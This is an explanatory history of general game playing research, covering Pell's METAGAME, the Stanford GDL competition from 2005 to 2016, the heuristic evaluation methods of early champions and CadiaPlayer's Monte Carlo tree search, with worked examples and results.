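# What Two Decades of General Game Playing Research Foretold About General Agents

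## What general game playing is, and what a demonstration can predict

General game playing (GGP) is the attempt to build one program that can play many different games, including games its authors never saw. The field took shape around a competition that Stanford University's logic group began in 2005. The organisers sent each program the rules of an unfamiliar game, written in a logic language called the Game Description Language (GDL), and the program had to play without human help. Researchers later asked the same of video game agents and, more recently, of language models.

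Most famous game programs do something narrower. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, played only chess. According to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*, its speed was 200 million positions a second. The page also describes how the team prepared for the match after losing to Kasparov the year before. They improved the endgame databases, strengthened the evaluation function (the formula that scores how good a position is) and hired more grandmasters as advisers. In each case, people supplied knowledge about chess. Programmers of a general player can't do the same, because they don't know which game it will have to play.

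In *METAGAME* (1992), Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, imagines a researcher who will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and will earn money for each win against strong players. If the game is chess, experts in computer games could recommend the best chess program. If nobody has worked on the game, they could suggest little more than searching many moves ahead and finding a human expert who can explain what matters. Pell worried that when a specialised program wins, the win may show only that its programmer analysed the game well.

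### What counts as a game

A program that accepts any game needs a definition of "game" that mentions no particular one. The usual definition has four parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the start;
- for each state $s$, the legal moves $L(s)$ of each player;
- a transition function $T$, which takes a state and the chosen moves and returns the next state;
- payoffs, which give each player a score in every state where the game ends.

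In tic-tac-toe, for example, a state is the contents of the nine cells plus whose turn it is. The game starts with nine blank cells and X to move, and a legal move marks any blank cell. If X has taken a corner and O the centre, X has seven legal moves, and each leads to exactly one next state, with one more X on the board and O to move. The game ends when someone completes a line or the board fills up. On the Stanford competition's scale, a win scores 100, a draw 50 and a loss 0.

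There are only about 5,000 states, so a program can solve the game by working backwards. It writes down X's payoff in every finished position. Then it gives each earlier position the best value that the player to move can reach, so that when X is to move

$$V(s) = \max_{m \in L(s)} V(T(s,m)),$$

and when O is to move the maximum becomes a minimum. The starting position comes out at 50: with best play, a draw.

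This procedure contains nothing about noughts, crosses or lines. It runs unchanged on any two-player game in which the players take turns, one side's gain is the other's loss, and nobody hides anything. In principle, then, a general player for such games is a few lines of code. In practice chess has far too many positions to list, and the difficulty lies in choosing a good move after looking at a tiny fraction of them. (Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many simulated games from the current position and favours moves that did well, is one way of choosing.)

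### Four levels of help

An agent may receive all of this definition or almost none of it. Work on general agents falls into four levels, from most help to least:

1. *Written rules.* The agent can read how the states, moves, transitions and payoffs work, in a logic language or in plain English. The Stanford competition worked this way, and *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) examines language models in the same position.
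2. *A forward model only.* The agent can't read the rules, but it can put questions to a simulator: from this state, what follows if I make this move?
3. *The screen and a score.* The agent sees the picture a human player would see and a number that goes up when things go well. To learn what a button does, it has to press it.
4. *Observations with no stated goal.* The agent gets no instructions, and nobody tells it what winning means.

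The last of these is recent. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. A model has to discover how each game works and infer its goal before it can pursue it. The ARC Prize Foundation has evaluated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on these games.

Each step down the list takes away part of the definition, and the agent has to rebuild that part or do without it. Going from rules to a simulator is fairly mechanical. Luo and colleagues' Code World Models method turns natural-language rules and some recorded play into a program that computes transitions, legal moves and endings. Recovering rules from a simulator is harder, because a simulator gives information about one move at a time, not general rules. At the third level, the agent can also no longer try a move and take it back.

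The levels measure how much help an agent gets, not how hard the game is. Go with full rules is much harder to play well than many arcade games without them. The levels also leave out some kinds of help, such as practice and easier controls. An agent that sees only the screen and a score may still have trained for millions of frames on the same game used to report its results. Luo and colleagues describe four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon that started in a random Minecraft world and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours. They did it by writing 2,783 programs for a software library that moves the character on command. The team describes this single run as the first end-to-end autonomous completion of the game. The run is weak evidence about whether the same agents could manage with a keyboard and mouse.

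### How agents learn to play

Four ideas recur at every level.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a reward signal. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each state, and after each step it nudges the old estimate towards what it has just found:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new state, $\alpha$ the size of the nudge and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. This update needs no forward model, which is why the method suits agents that have only a screen and a score.

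A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes on examples. Chess and video screens have far too many possible states for a table with one entry per state. Plaat (2026) explains in the textbook *Learning to Play* that a network has far fewer weights than there are states, so it has to generalise, and it can then give a value to positions that were not in its training examples.

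In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, added look-ahead search to self-play. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network trains on those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search.

A language-model agent starts from a neural network trained to predict text. Software called the harness passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out the moves it chooses. Unlike the other learners, it begins with a lot of knowledge, quite possibly including strategy guides for the game it is playing, so testers have trouble guaranteeing that a game is new to it.

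### Four things a demonstration can foretell

A demonstration is a published result that shows a system doing something in a chosen setting. It can help predict the future in four ways, and a result that is good evidence in one way may be useless in another.

A demonstration can predict that a *capability* will arrive, meaning that later systems will routinely do what the demonstrated system did under special conditions. It can also predict that a *method* will carry over to other problems. Luo and colleagues usefully distinguish reusing an algorithm from reusing trained weights. Their example of reusing an algorithm is DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one training configuration but learned a separate model and policy for each.

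A demonstration can also predict that people will keep using a *way of testing* after they have forgotten its first winners, and it can predict the *timing or order* of events.

Deep Blue's 1997 win was a good predictor of capability, since computers went on to dominate chess, but it was a less reliable guide to methods, tests and timing. Plaat traces the division of a chess program into a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and AlphaGo Zero still has both parts. But AlphaGo Zero uses a trained network in place of grandmasters' advice, and it no longer searches in Deep Blue's exhaustive style. Researchers kept the match against a human champion as a test but moved from chess to Go. The 1997 match gave no guide to timing. Plaat recalls that experts thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away when AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat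 the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

Under this scheme, a line of work is a dead end only if it predicted none of the four. A program that nobody has run for twenty years is not a dead end if its testing method survived or if its authors were right about what would come next.

### The problem of hindsight

People remember successes and forget failures, which distorts any history of predictions. For example, according to Plaat, researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games, and "many Master's theses of stubborn students" confirmed it. In 1996 the Go program NeuroGo combined a neural network with reinforcement learning but played no better than the hand-tuned programs of its day. Then in 2013 a network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels, and three years later AlphaGo, which also used neural networks, beat Lee Sedol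 at Go.

NeuroGo now looks like an ancestor, but in 2005 a fair-minded observer would have called it a dead end, along with all those theses. Both readings work backwards from the outcome. Working backwards always finds a forerunner, because with enough forgotten projects some of them will resemble whatever won, but it can't show whether the forerunner was informative before the result came in.

Builders' own recollections have a related weakness. IBM credits Deep Blue with later uses in financial modelling, data mining and drug development. That may be true, but a list the company drew up afterwards is poor evidence that the 1997 match predicted any of those uses. Fame also skews the record. Plaat remarks that general game playing is arguably less spectacular than chess or Go because it has no human world champion to beat.

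The remedy is to judge each case by the claims made for it at the time and the help its system had, to count the claims that failed, and to date every verdict of "dead end".

### Two precursors

General game playing began before 2005. The French researcher Jacques Pitrat described a program for chess-like games in 1968, and two later efforts produced claims clear enough to check.

Pell answered the thought experiment by proposing a contest, Metagame, in which programs would receive the rules of newly generated games and play many matches without human help. He wanted the games to come from a public generator, so that entrants would know what kind of game to expect but could not analyse the actual games beforehand. *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* presents one such generator, which chooses piece movements, board size and other features at random, from a class of games that includes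 most aspects of chess, checkers, shogi and Chinese chess.

Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, also describes a player he built, METAGAMER, which analysed a game's rules to work out, among other things, how much each piece was worth. Its values resembled those experts use in known games, and they were good enough for competitive play the first time it played a new one. METAGAMER did not learn from experience, and Pell thought later programs that did would probably have a clear advantage.

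Pell's claims about how to test programs have held up well. Twelve years after METAGAMER, the Stanford competition adopted exactly the conditions he described, with unseen games, rules delivered at the last moment and no human in the loop. His forecast of the order in which learning methods would develop was less accurate. In 1992 he expected programs to learn first by playing, with the better ones generalising from one game to another. Later they would learn from instruction, meaning earlier games or hand-picked examples, and after that teams of programs would exchange what they had learned. In backgammon, instruction came first. By Plaat's account, the 1990 program Neurogammon learned from 400 example games, and only its successor, TD-Gammon, used reinforcement learning. Generalisation between games did not come as early as Pell expected either. As Plaat points out, AlphaZero, DeepMind's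 program for chess, shogi and Go, learned each game from scratch.

Zillions of Games, a commercial program by Jeff Mallett and Mark Lefler, went on sale in late 1998. Meyers, in *First Universal Board Game program released* (1998), reported that it came with rules for 292 games and puzzles and quoted Mallett's aim of an AI that "understands game-play, not just chess". Like METAGAMER, the program worked out its evaluation function from the rules, using factors such as how freely the pieces could move, and then searched ahead much as a chess program does. It played poorly in games with very many legal moves, such as shogi. It could not play fairly in games with hidden information, because its engine used knowledge of every player's cards.

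Reuters' *Intelligent games* (1998) reported that Mallett hoped "to make programs like ChessMaster obsolete". Specialised chess programs stayed far ahead at chess, but the part of Zillions that let users write their own rules flourished. By November 2017 the Zillions website held 2,577 rule files by 462 authors.

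## The Stanford competition and its language for game rules, 2005–2016

The rule files that Zillions users wrote ran only on Zillions. A contest between programs from different laboratories needed a neutral language for game rules, and in 2005 Michael Genesereth's logic group at Stanford provided one, the Game Description Language (GDL). Pell co-wrote the announcement of the first competition.

### A game as a list of facts

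GDL represents a position as a list of facts. In tic-tac-toe the facts record what each cell holds and whose turn it is. The rest of a description consists of logical rules, and eight reserved words do most of the work. Here is most of tic-tac-toe:

```
(role x) (role o)

(init (control x))
(init (cell 1 1 blank))            ; likewise for the other eight cells

(<= (legal ?p (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (control ?p))
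    (true (cell ?row ?col blank)))
(<= (legal x wait) (true (control o)))
(<= (legal o wait) (true (control x)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?col ?p))     ; a new mark appears
    (does ?p (mark ?row ?col)))
(<= (next (cell ?row ?col ?held))  ; untouched cells stay as they are
    (true (cell ?row ?col ?held))
    (not (justmarked ?row ?col)))
(<= (next (control o)) (true (control x)))   ; the turn passes
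(<= (next (control x)) (true (control o)))

(<= terminal (line ?p))
(<= terminal (not open))
(<= (goal ?p 100) (line ?p))
(<= (goal ?p 50) (role ?p)
    (not (line x)) (not (line o)) (not open))
```

The arrow `<=` means "if", and a word that begins with a question mark is a variable. `role` names the players and `init` lists the facts that hold at the start. `true` checks whether a fact holds in the current position, `legal` defines the permitted moves, and `does` records the move a player has chosen. `next` defines the facts of the following position. `terminal` marks the end of the game, and `goal` sets each player's score. The author of a game can make up any other words. The full version of this game defines `line` (a player has three in a row), `open` (some cell is still blank) and `justmarked` (somebody has marked this cell on this step), and gives the loser a score of 0.

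Suppose X takes the centre. Every player moves on every step in GDL, so the record for this step is `(does x (mark 2 2))` and `(does o wait)`. The rule for new marks derives `(cell 2 2 x)`, the rule for untouched cells derives eight blank cells, and the rule for turns derives `(control o)`. Those ten facts are the new position. GDL has no way to delete facts. Each new position starts empty and contains only what some `next` rule puts there, so the old facts `(cell 2 2 blank)` and `(control x)` are gone.

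The rule for untouched cells looks like pedantry until someone leaves it out. The new position would then hold two facts: X has the centre, and it is O's turn. The other eight cells would be neither blank nor marked. With no blank cell on the list, `open` would be false, so `terminal` would be true, and since nobody has a line each player would score 50. The game would end in a draw after one move. (AI researchers call the general difficulty of spelling out everything an action leaves alone the frame problem.)

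GDL has no built-in concept of a board, a piece or a number, so if a game counts its turns, its rules have to list that 2 follows 1, that 3 follows 2, and so on. The organisers also scrambled the words in the rules before sending them out, so that names like `cell` would not hint at their meaning. Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, describe their entry in the first competition and give `(tcsh pico cpio) (tcsh cpio grep)` as an example of what scrambled counting might look like. A program can still work out that this is an ordering, because each item leads to one other, but it can't tell that the items are numbers.

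Even so, the language is compact. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reports that simple games like tic-tac-toe take fewer than 50 lines and chess takes several hundred. GDL covers finite games with any number of players, including games with simultaneous moves, but not games with chance or hidden information. An extension, GDL-II, added support for these in 2010, allowing games with dice and face-down cards.

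### Matches, rounds and winners

A program called the game manager ran each match. It sent every player a start message with the name of the match, the player's role and the complete rules. The message also set two time limits, a start clock for studying the rules before play began and a play clock for each move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* gives five or ten minutes for the start clock and one minute for the play clock, though some games allowed much less. After each step, the manager told all the players what everyone had done. If a player missed the deadline, the manager picked a legal move for it. Because messages travelled over a network, cautious programmers had their players send moves a few seconds early.

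Nine teams entered in 2005. They played in groups over three rounds, with games that included a three-player Chinese checkers and an Othello variant called Nothello. The final used Racetrack Corridor, in which two players move simultaneously, racing down separate tracks and building walls in each other's way. Later competitions had an open preliminary round of puzzles, two-player games and multiplayer games. The top eight teams advanced to playoffs at a major AI conference, where a match typically consisted of three two-player games. The competition drew around 10 to 15 entries a year, and for much of the period the winner received $10,000.

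The organisers often altered familiar games. For example, they put checkers on a cylinder and had players fill in nine tic-tac-toe boards in parallel. These changes made it harder for programmers to build in knowledge of the ordinary versions.

Eight programs won the twelve competitions.

| Year | Winner | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | Jim Clune |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
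| 2007, 2008 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat, Tristan Cazenave |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Éric Piette |

In some years the winning program also played a human. The human won the first of these matches, and the programs won all the others through 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty. The matches are weak evidence of the programs' strength because the human, like the program, was new to the game, and had about as long to think as a program that could check thousands of positions.

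### How the first players chose a move

A program that can work out the legal moves and their results can search ahead, but it still needs an evaluation function to score unfinished positions, and no expert can write one in advance for an unknown game. The first general players relied on heuristics that make some sense in almost any game. These rate a position higher if the player has many legal moves (mobility), if the opponent has few (inverse mobility), or if the position resembles a win (goal proximity).

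Which of these matters varies from game to game, so Cluneplayer used the start clock to find out. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, sets out a developed version of the method. The program scans the rules for things it can count, such as red pieces or black kings. It plays random moves to collect sample positions, and it keeps the counts that change gradually, on the theory that a quantity which jumps about from move to move is a poor guide. From these stable counts it builds three estimates. Payoff $P$ approximates the final score from 0 to 100, control $C$ measures who has more available moves on a scale from −1 to 1, and $T$ is the probability that the game is over. The value of a position is

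$$v = T P + (1-T)\,[\,S_C\,(50 + 50C) + S_P\,P\,],$$

where the weights $S_C$ and $S_P$ add up to 1 and depend on how stable control and payoff are. The program starts with 25 sample positions, fits everything, doubles the sample and fits again until the clock runs out.

After two hours with the rules of chess, Clune's program ranked the pieces in the textbook order, from queen down to pawn. In Othello, where beginners lose by grabbing as many discs as possible, it valued corners and edges. Clune also ran the program against a copy that scored each unfinished position as if the game had just ended there. The program averaged 100 points to the copy's 0 at chess but only 59 to 41 at cylinder checkers. The copy was a weak opponent at chess because this way of scoring gave it almost no information.

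The method could also fail badly, as it did in the 2006 final. The game was a checkers variant in which a player who can capture must capture, so an opponent who has to take a piece has very few legal moves. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent's moves. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, the best way it could find to do this was to give away its own pieces, mostly with no chance to recapture. Fluxplayer won the title.

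The version of the program in Clune's paper would probably have avoided this. The paper analyses cylinder checkers, a game with forced captures that the organisers introduced at the same competition and very likely the one from the final. The program still gave control nearly twice the weight of payoff (0.659 against 0.341), but by then it estimated control from how many pieces and kings each side had, so losing pieces lowered control as well as payoff. If one side gives away a piece in a level position early in the game, the formula's value drops from 50 to about 45. This change helps in checkers, but a few minutes of random play may still not reveal that a usually sensible rule of thumb is disastrous in the game being played.

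Fluxplayer (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007) scores a position by how nearly it satisfies the logical definition of winning. Ordinary logic can't measure partial progress, because a goal with three conditions is false whether two of them hold or none. Fluxplayer therefore gives a true condition a value a little below 1 and a false condition a value a little above 0, and combines them. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1 and are multiplied together, meeting none of the three conditions scores 0.001, meeting two scores 0.081 and meeting all three scores 0.729. But twenty true conditions would multiply out to about 0.12, close to the value of a false one, so Schiffel and Thielscher set a minimum value for true statements. The program also avoids ending the game until it has reached its goal, and it looks for boards and orderings in the rules so that it can measure how far a piece still has to travel.

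For evidence, Schiffel and Thielscher reviewed more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. Fluxplayer did better than its own average where the goal was a concrete arrangement or where partial success earned points. It did much better than its rivals where the goal was to collect a certain amount of something. It did poorly where every position within reach of the search looked equally far from winning. This is better evidence than most papers in the field offered, because Fluxplayer faced real opponents on games they hadn't chosen for it. However, a single program's results can't separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the search around it.

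Genesereth and Björnsson concluded that this generation's heuristics generally beat random play but failed in some games. From 2007, CadiaPlayer replaced them with Monte Carlo tree search, and by 2013 almost every competitor used some version of it.

### Factoring and compilation

Because the rules were written in logic, a program could improve without getting better at judging positions. It could analyse the rules to find a smaller game inside them, or translate them into a form that ran faster.

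The standard example of a game that splits into smaller ones is Hodgepodge, which consists of two games, such as chess and Othello, played side by side. Each turn includes one move in each. If one game offers $a$ moves and the other $b$, a program that searches them together has to consider every combination, which means $(ab)^n$ positions when looking $n$ steps ahead. Searching the two games separately reduces the total to $a^n + b^n$. With 30 moves in one game, 10 in the other and four steps of look-ahead, that is 820,000 positions instead of 8.1 billion.

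Genesereth points out in *General Game Playing*, a 2024 paper on teaching with the competition's games, that the time needed to find such a split is often proportional to the length of the rules, however large the game is. Researchers published several methods for finding these splits, but in 2013 Genesereth and Björnsson wrote that nobody had used factoring effectively in competition. They added that the competition had only just begun to emphasise games with this kind of structure. That probably explains much of the delay, since a team short of time had little reason to build a factoring module for games it might never face.

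Compiling the rules helped in every game. Early players ran GDL through an interpreter for Prolog, a general logic programming language, and proving each legal move from the rules was slow. From 2009 researchers published compilers that turned GDL into C++ or other faster code. Programs could also fill in all the variables in advance and turn the rules into a propositional network, in effect a circuit of logic gates that computes the next position.

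Genesereth and Björnsson say this increased speed by orders of magnitude, and Kowalski and Szykuła reprint figures that support this in *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*. In one set of tests, a plain rule prover played 0.06 random games of chess a second from GDL rules. In another, a propositional network played 45. The hardware differed, and the rules may have too, but neither is likely to explain a 750-fold difference.

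Even so, the gain in look-ahead is modest. A chess position has around 30 legal moves, so searching 750 times as many positions extends an exhaustive search by roughly two moves. Factoring reduces the exponential growth, but only in games that can be split into parts. Compilation became the more useful of the two for competitors, partly because Monte Carlo methods benefit directly from every extra simulated game.

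### Why it faded

The organisers had said from the start that the technology would be useful in business, electronic commerce and military operations. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010), the conference's notice for that year's event, repeated the claim. Three years later Genesereth and Björnsson conceded that the technology had "not yet found widespread application outside of GGP". They expected that to change as the games came to resemble real problems more closely.

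The competition ran for the last time in 2016. One explanation, probably among several, is that it had achieved its purpose of getting people to work on the subject. Kowalski and Szykuła date the rapid growth of research on the Stanford system from 2005 to about 2015–2017, so the event stopped near the peak.

Once nearly every entrant used Monte Carlo tree search, much of the remaining advantage came from running the game rules quickly, which Kowalski and Szykuła describe as crucial to success in tournaments. The competition did not limit hardware, so a program running on a laptop could face one running on a cluster. Most teams kept their code private, and the published programs were hard for others to run, so newcomers had to rebuild a great deal before trying a new idea.

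GDL itself had also become a handicap. In the tests that measured 45 random chess games a second with GDL, a newer language called Regular Boardgames reached 523. Kowalski and Szykuła also report that a simple program that learned by trial and error easily beat Sancho, the 2014 champion, in several tests on chess-like games. The program used its own, narrower rule language, which had boards and pieces built in, while Sancho had to rely on GDL. The programs ran on different machines, so the margin means little, but the result still suggests that a program is at a real disadvantage when it has to work out from bare logic what a piece is.

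WoodStock won the competition on 25 August 2016. By then, the rest of the field was more excited about AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol five months earlier. AlphaGo very likely drew students and attention away from general game playing, though this is hard to prove.

The most obvious reason hand-written logic didn't become the basis of general agents is that somebody has to write it. A GDL player can't play a game until a person has written complete and exact rules for it, including every fact that a move leaves unchanged. That is feasible for checkers, but nobody has such a description of an office or a website, and an agent that sees only a screen doesn't have one even for its video game.

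The competition also prevented programs from using any prior knowledge they might have. Scrambling words and hiding the names of games was a fair way to stop cheating, but it made it very hard to carry lessons from one game to the next, which the organisers had listed as an opportunity in 2005. In practice, a champion began each match knowing nothing about the previous one. Language models get much of their strength from the meanings of words, which the scrambling removed. They know, for example, that something called a rook probably moves in straight lines.

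The work was arguably still worthwhile. Players stopped using logic to choose moves but kept using it to simulate the game. Every Monte Carlo player needed an exact way to compute the result of a move, and it got one by processing the GDL rules. Code World Models, a recent method, serves the same purpose by turning English rules, which are messier than GDL, into a program.

WoodStock, the last champion, used both logic and simulation, which is another reason not to dismiss the approach too quickly. *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), an announcement from CRIL, the French laboratory where Piette built the program, credits the win to his doctoral thesis. The program translated GDL into a constraint problem, a set of variables and conditions that a solver can reason about. According to CRIL, the solver combined this reasoning with random sampling and looked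 for symmetries to avoid wasting time on equivalent positions.

Genesereth wrote in 2024 that the Stanford course built on the competition was among the most popular on campus, though he was describing his own course.

### What the competition predicted

The competition was a fairly good predictor of capability. It grew out of a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, for an "advice taker", a machine that people could direct by telling it things instead of programming it. From 2005 onwards the competition showed this working for games, and researchers now give language models the rules of unfamiliar games in much the same way. But the players had perfect rules and never had to perceive anything, so their success gave no information about agents that have to discover the rules themselves.

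The competition's first two winners were a poor guide to method. Within a couple of years, hand-designed heuristics were no longer a viable route to general play, and that remains true as of December 2026. Simulation, starting with CadiaPlayer, fared better.

The competition's most lasting contribution is its way of testing. An essay in Scientific American proposes a "Gardner test", in which an AI learns the rules of a game only when play begins and must then play without human help. The essay credits general game playing for the idea.

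The organisers misjudged the timing of games with hidden information. In 2005 they planned to use such games in later competitions, but in 2013 Genesereth and Björnsson still described them as a variation for the future. A German competition had already run a track for them in 2011, according to the University of New South Wales's list of events. Insiders predicted the field's direction little better. In *General Game Playing*, a set of Stanford ACM slides from around 2010, Sam Schreiber noted that simulation-based programs had won three years in a row, but he still thought it unclear which approach would win out. His own simulation-based player won the following year.

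## CadiaPlayer and Monte Carlo tree search, 2007

CadiaPlayer, a program by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson of Reykjavik University, had the first two of those three wins and won again in 2012. It used Monte Carlo tree search, while the earlier champions had relied on rules of thumb about mobility or piece counts.

### The idea comes from Go

Nobody had found a good evaluation function for Go, even on a small 9×9 board. Rémi Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Go has few quiet positions where a search can stop and assign a score, because most positions are still unsettled even when no capture is available.

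An alternative was to finish the game many times with random moves and average the results. Both sides play equally badly, so the one with the better position wins more often over many games. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a later review of the field, adds that random play separates positions that are easy to win from those that are hard to win, which matters against opponents who make mistakes.

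In 2006 Coulom combined this averaging with a search tree that grew with every simulated game. His program, Crazy Stone, won a six-round 9×9 tournament, though he thought luck was probably a main factor. He reports that it then won the 9×9 gold medal at that year's Computer Olympiad. It was still weaker than the conventional program GNU Go, winning 25% of games against it with four minutes each and 36% with sixteen.

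The same year, *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, introduced UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), a rule for deciding which moves to simulate. It comes from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but a machine that has paid badly twice may just have been unlucky.

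### One simulated game, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps a tree of positions in memory. For each move in the tree, it stores how often the program has tried the move and the average result. It then repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it chooses the move with the highest value of $$Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$ where $Q$ is the move's average result, $n$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position and $C$ is a constant. Untried moves go first.
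2. *Expansion.* When the simulated game leaves the tree, the program adds the first new position to it.
3. *Simulation.* Both sides play on quickly, in the simplest version at random, until the game ends. This part is often called a playout.
4. *Backup.* The program takes the final score and updates the count and average of every move it chose inside the tree.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the program tries a move and grows slowly while the program tries other moves. CadiaPlayer set the constant at 40 on the competition's 0–100 scale, which is 0.4 if a win counts as 1. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, split among three moves:

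| Move | Tries | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.157 | 0.657 |
| C | 10 | 0.45 | 0.271 | 0.721 |

The program tries move C next, even though C has the worst average, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If that simulation ends in a loss, C's total drops to 0.668, still just above A's. After a second loss it drops to 0.623, and the program tries A next. If time had run out at 100 visits, CadiaPlayer would have played A, the move with the highest average.

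The average for the whole position is 0.525, a little below A's 0.55, because the program ran 40 simulations on worse moves. As simulations concentrate on the best move, this gap closes, and the averages approach the values that exact backwards calculation would give. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for one-player decision problems of limited length, the chance of picking a wrong first move falls to zero as simulations increase. In their tests on artificial two-player games, the number of simulations UCT needed was roughly the square root of the number of possible lines of play, similar to alpha-beta, the standard search method in chess programs. For a game 20 moves long with two choices at each move, that is around a thousand simulations instead of a million.

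The proof doesn't say that the program will get there within a one-minute play clock. In a big game it usually won't.

### CadiaPlayer's results

Unlike a Go program, a general player can't assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. CadiaPlayer therefore kept separate average scores for each player, and each simulated player chose moves using its own averages.

The 2007 preliminaries involved over 40 games, according to CADIA, the university's AI laboratory. Finnsson and Björnsson's *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* (2008) reports that CadiaPlayer took over 85% of the available points in the second half, which had the more complex games, while its closest rivals all took well under 70%. The preliminaries are better evidence than the knockout finals, which used only a handful of games and, as Finnsson and Björnsson concede, involved some luck.

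Ary and Jigsawbot also relied on simulated games that year, but without UCT, and neither won. Ary's developers had added UCT by 2008, and Ary won the next two titles. The heuristic approach lost the lead in 2007 but stayed competitive. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) note in *CADIAPLAYER* that Cluneplayer, the heuristic program that won in 2005, finished second in each of the next three competitions, though by 2008 it could switch to simulation when a game seemed to suit it.

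The 2008 paper tested how much UCT contributed. Its first baseline ran random games and chose the move with the best average result. The second also kept a tree in memory but gave no bonus for uncertainty. Each pairing played 250 games with 30 seconds a move. The last column shows an improved CadiaPlayer against the UCT version.

| Game | UCT against random games only | UCT against random games with a tree | Improved version against UCT |
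|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 54.2% |
| Checkers | 91.8% | 71.4% | 54.4% |
| Othello | 84.0% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| Breakthrough | 80.0% | 74.8% | 90.0% |

These large effects held up when Björnsson and Finnsson ran the comparison on eight games in 2009. But every player in the table is a version of the same program, so the experiment is good evidence only that UCT is a better way to allocate simulations. The evidence that simulation beats heuristics comes from the competition, where teams also differed in hardware and programming skill.

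Finnsson and Björnsson also gave one copy of the program twice as much time per move as the other. The copy with more time scored between 63% and 78%, and its advantage was about as large at 40 seconds a move as at 10.

### Why it beat hand-made heuristics

An evaluation function builds in assumptions about what matters in a game. In the 2006 final, Cluneplayer's function rewarded restricting the opponent, and the program gave away its pieces to do it. A program that uses simulations doesn't need a rule about the value of pieces, because the side with fewer checkers loses more of the random games and so has a lower average score. Finnsson and Björnsson's main argument is that simulations capture properties like this, which would be hard to learn explicitly and write into a formula.

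They also argue that if something steers UCT towards bad moves, the results of the simulated games eventually correct it, whereas a program with a bad evaluation function pursues the wrong aim for the entire game. This difference matters a lot when the program has had only minutes to study the rules. Simulations are also easy to divide among processors, and CadiaPlayer used 8 to 12 processors in the 2007 finals.

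The competition's own conditions probably helped too, since every program had an exact simulator and no rival could arrive with expert knowledge.

### Where random games mislead

Simulation works best when the average result from a position is at least a rough guide to the result with best play, which is not the case in some games.

One of them is Breakthrough, in which each side has two rows of pawns and wins by getting one to the far edge. Finnsson and Björnsson describe a position where CadiaPlayer favored pushing an advanced pawn one square further. White could capture it, but every other reply lost, so a White player choosing at random usually lost and the push looked excellent. UCT would gradually discover the capture inside the tree, but the random play beyond it kept no memory, so it repeated the mistake and fed misleading results back into the tree.

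Their remedy was to record each move's average score, whatever the position, and to favour the better moves during playouts. With their setting, a move averaging 70 points is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one averaging 50. The improved version won 90% of its Breakthrough games against the old one. The 65% in Othello is a fairer sign of its general value, because the researchers had designed the change after watching the program fail at Breakthrough. In the 2009 tests it made no measurable difference in Connect-4 or Quarto. Choosing playout moves well became a research topic of its own, since the performance of MCTS depends heavily on the simulation strategy, as Tak, Winands and Björnsson write in *N-Grams and the Last-Good-Reply Policy applied in General Game Playing*.

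Chess-like games were harder. In Skirmish, which uses a reduced set of chess pieces and rewards capturing, random players can move for a long time without making progress, so each simulated game takes too long. Stopping early would require scoring unfinished positions, which the method was supposed to avoid. Finnsson and Björnsson add in *CadiaPlayer*, their paper on the 2010 version, that simulation reveals too slowly that a rook is worth more than a pawn, and the game is lost by the time the averages reflect the difference.

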